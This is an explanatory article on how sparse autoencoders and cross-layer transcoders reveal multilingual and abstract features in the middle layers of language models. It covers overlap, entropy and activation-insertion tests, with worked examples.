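# Abstract and multilingual concepts in the middle layers of language models

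## Layers, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody designed. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent. In one of its main methods, researchers break the activations down into a large set of simpler components and examine what each one responds to. Some components respond to a single word, while others respond to an idea however a text expresses it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes components in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model that respond to sarcasm or to errors in computer code, and many that respond to the same concept in several languages. Researchers have reported that these abstract components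 are most common around the middle of the network.

### How a transformer builds up its activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and converts the result back into a vector of the original length. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into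 probabilities for the next token.

Neither block replaces what came before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that each block takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum, which they call the residual stream. For one token, after three layers:

x = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

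Here e is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

This gives "early", "middle" and "late" their meaning. After the first layer, the stream at a token holds the token's identity and whatever one round of attention has brought in from its neighbours. Near the end, the unembedding must be able to convert the vector into a specific next token. The middle layers, roughly the central third by depth (layers 33 to 64 in a 96-layer model), are less constrained by either the input token or the next-token prediction. Because the stream accumulates, a concept that researchers detect at layer 40 may have been added at layer 15 and remained since.

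### Neurons, directions and superposition

Interpreting such a network one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to ask for web pages) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic. There is even less reason to interpret the residual stream one coordinate at a time. Its axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

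Most work in the field therefore looks instead for features, meaning directions in a model's activations that stand for properties of the text. For example, a model could represent the property "this text is in French" by adding a multiple of a particular vector to its activations, where the size of the multiple indicates how strongly the property is present. When several properties hold at once, their vectors add up. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

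Directions may also explain polysemantic neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are *almost* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction. Any one neuron would then contribute to many unrelated features. The drawback is interference, in which a strong feature also registers faintly as every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference is a minor problem if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

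In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it came to store all five, each as a different direction in the two-dimensional space. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But there is reason to expect similar pressure in the residual stream, because a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

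Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why some neurons respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two. Training would therefore favour a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

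### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and only a few are present at any one token, it should be possible to recover them from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. It learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, it has two parts. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is:

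fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the active directions:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In these formulas x is the model's activation vector at one token, and i runs over the dictionary entries. The vector wᵢ holds the encoder weights for entry i, and wᵢ · x measures how far x points along them. The bias bᵢ is a single number that sets how large this measurement must be before the entry switches on. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result fᵢ(x) is the activation of entry i. Its direction is dᵢ, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt copy of x. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

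loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and is weighted by the constant λ. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave the copy unchanged.

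In a small invented example, the stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has four entries. The model is reading a French sentence, and at the token "hiver" (winter) the stream is x = (3, 1). Each entry's encoder weights equal its direction, every bias is −0.5, and c is zero.

| Entry responds to | Direction dᵢ | wᵢ · x | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seasons | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
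| French text | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| court cases | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| computer code | (−0.8, −0.6) | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0 |

Two of the four entries are active. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), which misses the original by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the reconstruction error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. All directions have length 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 0.3, and the loss at this token is 0.8. Biases of zero would make the reconstruction exact and reduce the loss to 0.4, so this token pushes the biases higher during training. Other tokens push them lower. In an English text about a trial, with x = (−1.2, 1.6), the court-case entry has an activation of 1.5, but the French entry is also active, at 1.1, because its direction is close to the court-case one. A lower bias on the French entry would suppress this interference. With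 thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between directions can be far smaller.

If the model instead processes "winter" in an English sentence and the stream is (3, 0), the seasons entry again has an activation of 2.5 and the French entry has an activation of 0. Researchers call an entry that activates for the same concept across many languages a multilingual or language-independent feature.

Papers use different names for the dictionary entries. Templeton and colleagues call them features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them latents, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the model is supposed to contain. The distinction is useful because a latent may match a feature of the model, a fragment of one, or nothing of interest. McDougall and colleagues also use a different sparsity penalty, which counts the active latents instead of summing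 their activations. This separates choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. Summing ties the two together, so in the example above, the penalty is higher when the seasons latent is strongly active than when it is weakly active.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token. The vectors rebuilt from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, but not all of it, so the latents are only a partial inventory of what the layer represents. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

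An ordinary SAE describes only the layer it was trained on, so comparing layers requires an SAE for each one. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but still expects the tools to be useful.

### Cross-layer transcoders

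Some of the evidence about depth comes from transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding its own input, so it stands in for a step of the model's computation. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design allows one latent to represent a feature that the model carries through many layers, which separate dictionaries would record as many different latents. The "layer" of a CLT latent is the layer where it reads, though most of its effect may come later. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely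 next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts. CLTs can also misrepresent how a model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates, in a toy model whose workings are known, that a CLT can turn a computation of several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. Evidence from a CLT about where a computation happens therefore needs some independent support.

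### How a latent gets its label

Training doesn't label latents. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. Because there can be millions of latents, they use another language model for this last step. The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), which used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 described one of the first five latents in one of their early-layer dictionaries as responding to parts of names, another to words beginning with "w", and another to legal terms and court references.

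In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) label latents by first recording their activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they then show an "explainer" model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask for a short description. For one latent that was active on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

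The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be specific and fit those passages, but miss much of the latent's other activity. Labels based on excerpts from the full range of activation strengths can be too vague to be informative. The excerpts are also short, so a latent that tracks something over several paragraphs may show no visible pattern in 32 tokens.

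Another difficulty is that these labels describe only the text that activates a latent. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its function might be to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and the label would be the same in either case. Paulo and colleagues call a feature an *output feature* if its effect on the model's output is easy to describe. They found one in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

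### Where abstract features lie, and what their scores mean

Ameisen and colleagues labelled features by hand and found, roughly, that features for specific input tokens are common in early layers, features that promote specific output tokens are common in late layers, and those in between are more abstract and take more work to label. This impression from hand-labelled examples doesn't establish how sharp the pattern is, whether it holds in other models, or whether the middle layers are really neutral between languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) are among those who have tried to measure the pattern. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, they use models they trained on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

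The remark that middle-layer features take more work to label also raises a measurement problem. Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text. A moderate score for an abstract feature could mean that the feature is diffuse, with activity spread thinly over many tokens and contexts. It could also mean that the feature is coherent but the test is poorly suited to ideas that no particular word indicates. It is also unsettled whether scores are lowest in the middle layers, since OpenAI suspected in 2023 that later layers were harder to explain.

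## What counts as a language-independent feature and what counts as an abstract one

A language-independent feature responds to the same content in any language. The instances of an abstract feature share a meaning or function but no particular words or surface form. Many features have both properties, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

The condition for abstractness has to hold within a single language. Otherwise a feature for any translatable word would meet it, because "bridge", "pont" and "мост" share a meaning but are spelled differently. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on the word "bridge" in several languages. It is language-independent but not abstract, because within English one could predict its activity by searching for a single word.

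A latent that activated only on the word "justice" would be a word detector, even though justice is an abstract idea. To count as abstract, it would also have to activate on new examples that have the meaning without the word. Neuroscientists use a similar criterion. In his abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna defines abstraction as finding a feature common to a number of examples and treats generalization to new examples as its signature.

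### General, frequent and multimodal features

Researchers also describe features as general, frequent or multimodal, and none of these words means the same as "abstract".

A general feature covers a wide range of content. How general a latent is depends partly on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues used three dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. They found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest, two in the middle-sized one, and eleven more-specific latents in the largest. A narrow latent is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the broader concept.

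A frequent feature is active on a large share of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) defines "high frequency" as more than 10% of tokens. Frequent latents aren't necessarily language-independent. In a model trained on equal amounts of five languages, Harrasse and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 5% of tokens responded mainly to one language. Frequent latents aren't necessarily faults in the dictionary either, since Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that they often reflect something meaningful in the model.

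A multimodal feature responds to the same thing in text and in images. Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet do this even though Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text. Spelling can't explain a response to images, but some multimodal latents are stronger evidence of abstractness than others. A latent that activates on a bridge's name and on a photograph of the bridge may represent only that object. Another latent activates on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These have little in common except the idea of covert access.

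### Overlap between translations

The simplest test of language independence is to run a text and its translation through the model and compare the latents that are active on each. If A and B are the two sets of active latents, their Jaccard overlap is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. Suppose the original and its translation each have 15 active latents and share 8 of them. Then 7 are active only on the original and 7 only on the translation, which makes 22 in total, and the overlap is 8/22, or about 0.36. This is lower than the fraction of each text's latents that are shared (8/15, or about 0.53) because the denominator includes the unmatched latents from both texts. For the same reason, two sets of equal size that share half their members score only a third.

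The score therefore needs reference points. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, provides some for Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 300 sentences and SAEs with roughly 10 to 20 active latents per token. Karne compared the latents active at the last token of each sentence and averaged over all layers. The overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. If each sentence has 15 active latents, the paraphrases share about 8 and the unrelated sentences share between 3 and 4.

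The practical maximum is also well below 1. When Karne compared English sentences with English paraphrases, the overlap was 0.63, which means they shared between 11 and 12 of 15 latents. Rewording alone changes about as many latents as the further switch to Russian does. A researcher who compared the Russian figure with 1 would attribute too much of the difference to language.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the same formula to whole paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. It counted every feature active anywhere in a paragraph, and used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, because some latents are active on almost any text and longer texts give them more chances to appear. If 5 of the 15 latents in the earlier example were active on every text, even two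 unrelated texts would overlap by at least 5/25, or 0.2.

Subtracting a baseline corrects for latents of that kind, but not for latents that represent other text that stays the same in translation. A date or a sum of money may look the same in English and Russian, and a latent for it would raise the overlap between a sentence and its translation without raising the baseline. Overlap is also measured for a pair of texts as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the 8 common latents represent the topic of the sentence and which represent the full stop at its end.

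### Entropy over languages

To classify individual latents, one can instead count how often each is active in each language. Harrasse and colleagues did this on 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, divided equally among English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A latent counts as active in a sequence if it is active on at least one of the 16 tokens. Let pₗ be the share of a latent's active sequences that are in language l. The normalized entropy is:

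H = −(Σₗ pₗ ln pₗ) / ln 5

Dividing the sum by ln 5 (about 1.609), its largest possible value with five languages, puts the result between 0 and 1. A latent active in only one language has an entropy of 0. A latent active in 200 sequences of each language has five shares of 0.2 and an entropy of 1. A latent with counts of 900, 25, 25, 25 and 25 has one share of 0.9 and four of 0.025. The large share contributes 0.095 to the sum and each small one 0.092, for a total of 0.464. Dividing by ln 5 gives an entropy of about 0.29.

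The calculation is meaningful only if the sample contains equal amounts of each language. In a corpus that is 90% English, with the rest split evenly among the other four languages, a perfectly language-independent latent would produce the counts in the second example and score 0.29. Another solution is to calculate, for each language, the probability that the latent is active on a token, and then take the entropy of those probabilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* does this to find latents specific to one language.

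Latents with the same entropy can also have very different activation patterns. A latent that is equally active in English, French and German, and never in Arabic or Chinese, has an entropy of ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. It may only be detecting the Latin alphabet. A latent with activation counts of 800, 100, 100, 100 and 100 across the five languages has the same entropy, although it is active in all of them and strongly favours one. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses a threshold rule, which assigns a latent to a language by comparing its activation probability in that language with its probability in other languages, using a ratio of 0.8. If the comparison is with the latent's highest probability, the rule separates the two latents, assigning the first to three languages and the second to one.

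The result also depends on which activations one includes. Harrasse and colleagues calculated entropy on the general sample and on the 100 sequences that activated each latent most strongly. The scores from the top 100 were consistently lower, with the largest difference in the earliest layers. Many latents there respond mostly to one token but also tend to activate on unrelated tokens, probably because the dictionary has too few latents for all the tokens in five languages. These stray activations occur in several languages and raise the entropy, so a high score on a general sample can be partly noise.

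A more basic limitation is that entropy doesn't measure whether a latent activates on the same content in each language. A latent that activated equally often on French recipes and Arabic court reports would look just as multilingual as one that activated on recipes in both languages. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), which uses an SAE to remove language identity from text embeddings, cautions that units active in many languages may reflect a shared script, regularities in how the tokenizer splits words, or artifacts of the corpus. Using translated texts avoids part of this problem because the content is the same in each language.

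### Inserting a feature from another language

Overlap and entropy show when latents are active, but not whether the model uses them the same way in every language. To test that, researchers take a feature from a prompt in one language, insert it while the model processes another language, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small", using the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed a group of features that represent the operation "find the antonym" and activated a group of synonym features from an English prompt in its place. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with features for heat from an English prompt, the model produced the opposite of "hot", again in the language of each prompt.

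The researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, which is much stronger than anything that happens naturally. The output switched at about four times the usual activation. This switching point was similar in all three languages, which supports the claim that the features have the same function in each. Activity alone is weak evidence of a shared function. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified circuit for all three.

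Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a concept is separable from its language at all. Their method replaces the entire activation vector at a token. Suppose that the vector for a word is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

v = z(concept) + z(language)

If a model represents concept and language separately, averaging the vectors for "book" from several languages leaves the concept part unchanged and blurs the language part. If the two are entangled, the average should be an incoherent mixture that the model can't use. The researchers took vectors for "book" from five prompts with different pairs of languages, averaged them, and inserted the result into a prompt that asked Meta's Llama 2 7B to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", and across 200 pairs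 of prompts the average worked better than a vector from a single prompt. The average also worked better in every other model they tested.

One of the five source prompts contained the Chinese word for the concept, so part of the effect could have come from Chinese itself. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, ruled this out by taking vectors only from languages that did not appear in the target prompt, and they also left out English. For most pairs of languages, EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages, produced the inserted concept correctly about as often as in ordinary translation, or more often.

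Körner and colleagues also explain that an insertion succeeds only if the inserted vector represents the concept independently of language and the model can turn that vector into a word of the output language. If the model is weak in the output language, the test can fail even though the concept is language-independent. Insertion can also raise the score without making the model better at translating. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the model sometimes translated it as "avocado" when the reference answer was "attorney". After insertion it gave "attorney", because averaging over many languages had removed a double meaning that few of them have.

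Both teams tested only nouns, and Dumas and colleagues used simple ones that are easy to picture. They suggest that words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently. Their method also replaces a whole vector, which changes every active latent at once, so it shows that the model represents a concept independently of language but not that any particular latent does.

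### Six hard cases

The table applies the two definitions to four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature from Claude 3.5 Haiku and an invented comma detector.

| Active on | Language-independent? | Abstract? |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Yes | Weakly at most |
| Errors in code | Across programming languages | Yes |
| Functions that add | Demonstrated in Python | Yes |
| Transit infrastructure | Demonstrated in English | Yes, and general |
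| Commas | Yes | No |
| Opening quotation marks in French | No | No, but its role is general |

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is the clearest case of language independence. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, this latent had a higher average activation than any other. It also activates on photographs of the bridge, and when the researchers raised its activation to ten times the maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Nearly all of its strongest English examples, however, contain the bridge's name. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a rubric for separating concepts from surface patterns, in which a judge examines ten passages that strongly activate a latent. The latent passes if at least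 six share one concept or function and no surface rule is enough to explain them. The rubric counts named entities as surface rules, so the bridge latent would probably fail.

The code-error latent has the opposite profile. It activates on a misspelt variable name ("rihgt" for "right") in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English directions to turn right. It also activates on division by zero, on writing to an invalid memory address and on a function call with the wrong type of input. These errors share no words, so the latent is abstract, although it applies only to code. When the researchers activated it strongly on correct code, the model output a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model output the result the code would have produced without the bug.

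Latents that work in as many as three programming languages seem to be uncommon. Templeton and colleagues found that latents for Python code carried over to some extent to Java, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. They suspected that more abstract features would be more likely to span many languages, but their only concrete example was the code-error latent, which works in three programming languages. This is not the same as working in several human languages.

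The addition latent comes closest to a controlled demonstration of abstractness. It activates on the function name "bar" if the code defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not if it defines "bar" as multiplying them. In a second test, the code defined one function that adds and another that multiplies, and "bar" called one of them. The latent was active only when "bar" called the function that adds. Both versions contained the same plus sign and the same names, so neither can explain the difference. When researchers artificially activated the latent, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

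The transit latent activates on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It is more general than the code-error latent, but the evidence that it is abstract is weaker, because a latent that only responded to a long list of vehicles and structures would look similar. The wormholes are evidence against that explanation, since they are an unusual example that fits the idea of a passage between places. The latent even activates weakly on instructions about which holes to put a screw through.

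A comma detector would be language-independent in a trivial way, because one surface rule would explain all of its activity. Every language in Harrasse and colleagues' sample uses commas, so a latent that detected all of their commas could have an entropy close to 1. But Arabic and Chinese have their own comma characters, so a latent that detected only the Latin one would have an entropy closer to 0.68.

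The feature for opening quotation marks in French has near-zero entropy across languages because it is specific to French. Lindsey and colleagues found counterparts for other languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which helps the model continue in the right language. When they replaced one language's set of these and similar features with another's, the model still produced the opposite of "small", but in the new language. These features play the same role in every language, even though each is specific to one. A study that kept only high-entropy features would miss this part of the mechanism.

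### Why no test measures abstractness alone

Overlap shows that texts with the same meaning activate many of the same latents. Entropy shows that a latent is active about equally often in each language, and insertion shows that the model can use a representation from one language while writing in another. All three tests vary the language, so the latent for the word "bridge" would probably pass them. They don't test abstractness, which is about what happens when the wording changes within one language.

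Some newer measures come closer to identifying abstract features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) calculates how much of a latent's total activation falls on its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, that share exceeded one half for 30% to 78% of the top-ranked latents, which suggests many of them depend on particular words. But a low share doesn't prove that a latent is abstract. A latent that detected French text would spread its activation over thousands of tokens, and one for "bridge" in fifty languages could easily activate on more than 30.

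Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) argue in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* that neither a latent's label nor its effect on the output establishes how abstract it is. They examined latents that other researchers had used to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Most of the effective ones tracked positions in the text rather than harmful intent. They instead propose a score, FNL, that requires neither labels nor a language model as judge. In pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven latent, FNL ranked the context-dependent one higher 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is accurate enough to compare large groups of latents but would misclassify many individual ones.

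The most direct evidence that a feature is abstract comes from keeping the words the same and changing what they mean, as when comparing functions that add with functions that multiply. Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated features in code because one can state precisely what a program does and whether it is correct. They also found latents for sarcasm and inner conflict, but for these it is much harder to construct pairs with the same words but different meanings.

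## Where in the network language-independent features are found

Most research on where in the network these features appear tests language independence rather than abstractness, because translations are plentiful. Researchers usually explain the results with a three-stage account, which Körner and colleagues trace to several earlier studies. In their description, a model maps text from the input language into a shared space of concepts, processes the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language.

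Part of the first stage is joining tokens into words. The tokenizer that Harrasse and colleagues trained splits the Arabic word for "radar" into three pieces, none of which means anything alone. In their models, the layers up to layer 3 have to join such pieces before the model can represent what an Arabic word means. The last stage turns concepts back into tokens. After representing the concept "large", a model still has to choose between "large", "grand" and "大", and may have to spell the word out over several tokens.

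If this account is right, a text and its translation should activate different latents in the first layers, many of the same ones in the middle, and different ones near the output. The account does not specify where the middle stage begins and ends, or whether everything a model processes passes through it.

### Overlap between translations at each layer

Lindsey and colleagues tested where language-independent features are found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. For each layer and pair of languages, they measured how much the active features overlapped between translations of the same paragraph, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often active on both versions of a paragraph.

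Haiku's features overlapped more between languages than a smaller model's did, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model. English and French share many names and spellings, so some of their overlap could come from identical tokens. This is much less likely for Chinese, so the increase there is better evidence that the larger model represents more of its content by meaning. Two models are too few to attribute the difference to size alone, since they may also differ in their training data.

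Karne measured overlap at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs on the residual stream. The study used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script into the other without losing anything, so Karne could change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same. Other sentence pairs differ in wording or language. The last column of the table shows each average as the number of latents two sentences would share if each had 15 active.

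| Sentences compared | What differs | Average overlap | Shared, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 | 12.7 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 3.5 |

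Changing the script affects the features least, changing the wording affects them more, and changing the language affects them most. Most other pairs of languages would probably share fewer features than Serbian and Russian, which are closely related.

These averages combine layers that differ widely. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase falls in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declines. The overlap between two English wordings stays roughly flat throughout the network. At the peak, an English sentence shares about 11 out of 15 latents with a Russian paraphrase and between 11 and 12 with an English one. The difference is less than one latent, compared with about three over the whole network.

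Overlap between the two Serbian scripts remains high until a sharp drop near the output. Overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and declines through the second half of the network. The high early overlap is consistent with the three-stage account because the two languages share an alphabet and many word fragments. The late declines would be expected if the last layers choose particular words and letters, but Karne considers them only suggestive. If late layers specialized in particular languages, two unrelated Serbian sentences should also share more latents there, but their overlap stayed roughly flat.

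Karne also checked whether the results depended on the tools. An SAE dictionary 16 times larger gave lower overlaps but nearly the same curves. Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters showed the same general structure, although the smallest model's curves were noisier. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different research group, all the overlaps were lower (0.48 instead of 0.73 between scripts), and the overlap in meaning peaked in the middle of the network. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the results. Serbian needs about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin letters, but the difference in token count accounted for only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

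Comparing only the last token of each sentence affected the results. Averaging activations over all tokens gave results that varied erratically from layer to layer, and taking each latent's maximum over the sentence pushed nearly every overlap towards 1. The clear curves therefore describe what the model represents at the end of a sentence, which may differ from what it represents in the middle.

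### Latents sorted by language

To find out which layers contain language-independent latents, Harrasse and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across five languages. They trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters each. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training data, and the rest was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. All four models used the same tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between the models should come from their training data.

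In every model, average entropy was relatively low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve "U-shaped", though it is an upside-down U. A fifth model, trained without any English, had the same curve and peaked at layers 5 and 6, the middle two of its 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11). Llama 3.2 1B, an existing model from Meta, also had the rise and fall, apart from a jump in entropy at the last layer. The researchers suspect the jump is an artifact of how they trained the CLT, because some latents in that layer had very small activations that greatly affected the score.

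The averages give more weight to latents that are active more often, so some of the late decline may come from a few very active language-specific latents rather than a shortage of shared ones. Suppose a layer contains 99 latents with an entropy of 0.9, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and one French latent with an entropy of 0.1, active on 20% of tokens. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is (99 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (99 × 0.001 + 0.2), or 0.36. A single latent that is active on nearly all French text can therefore make a layer of mostly multilingual latents look language-specific. The late layers of these models do contain a small number of latents for each language that are active on between half and all of its tokens.

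Harrasse and colleagues did not find the pattern in the four-layer models they trained, where all the layers had similar entropy. They suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before separate stages appear, which is plausible because a four-layer model has little room for three stages. But these models also had fewer than half as many parameters and were trained on simple stories instead of web text, so the number of layers may not be the only cause.

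*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* seems at first to contradict the middle-layer peak. Andrylie and colleagues examined SAEs for all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. They assigned a latent to each language in which its activation probability was at least half its highest probability in any language. Latents specific to one language and those shared by two to eight were concentrated in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine to fifteen were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

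This is probably because the study counts only very frequent latents. It included a latent only if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language, and in at least 98% of the example texts. Of about 2 million latents, 540 language-specific and 503 shared ones qualified. A latent for winter or bridges could not qualify, because no ordinary topic appears in 98% of texts. The widely shared latents that do qualify are more likely to respond to punctuation, common grammatical patterns or the layout of a text.

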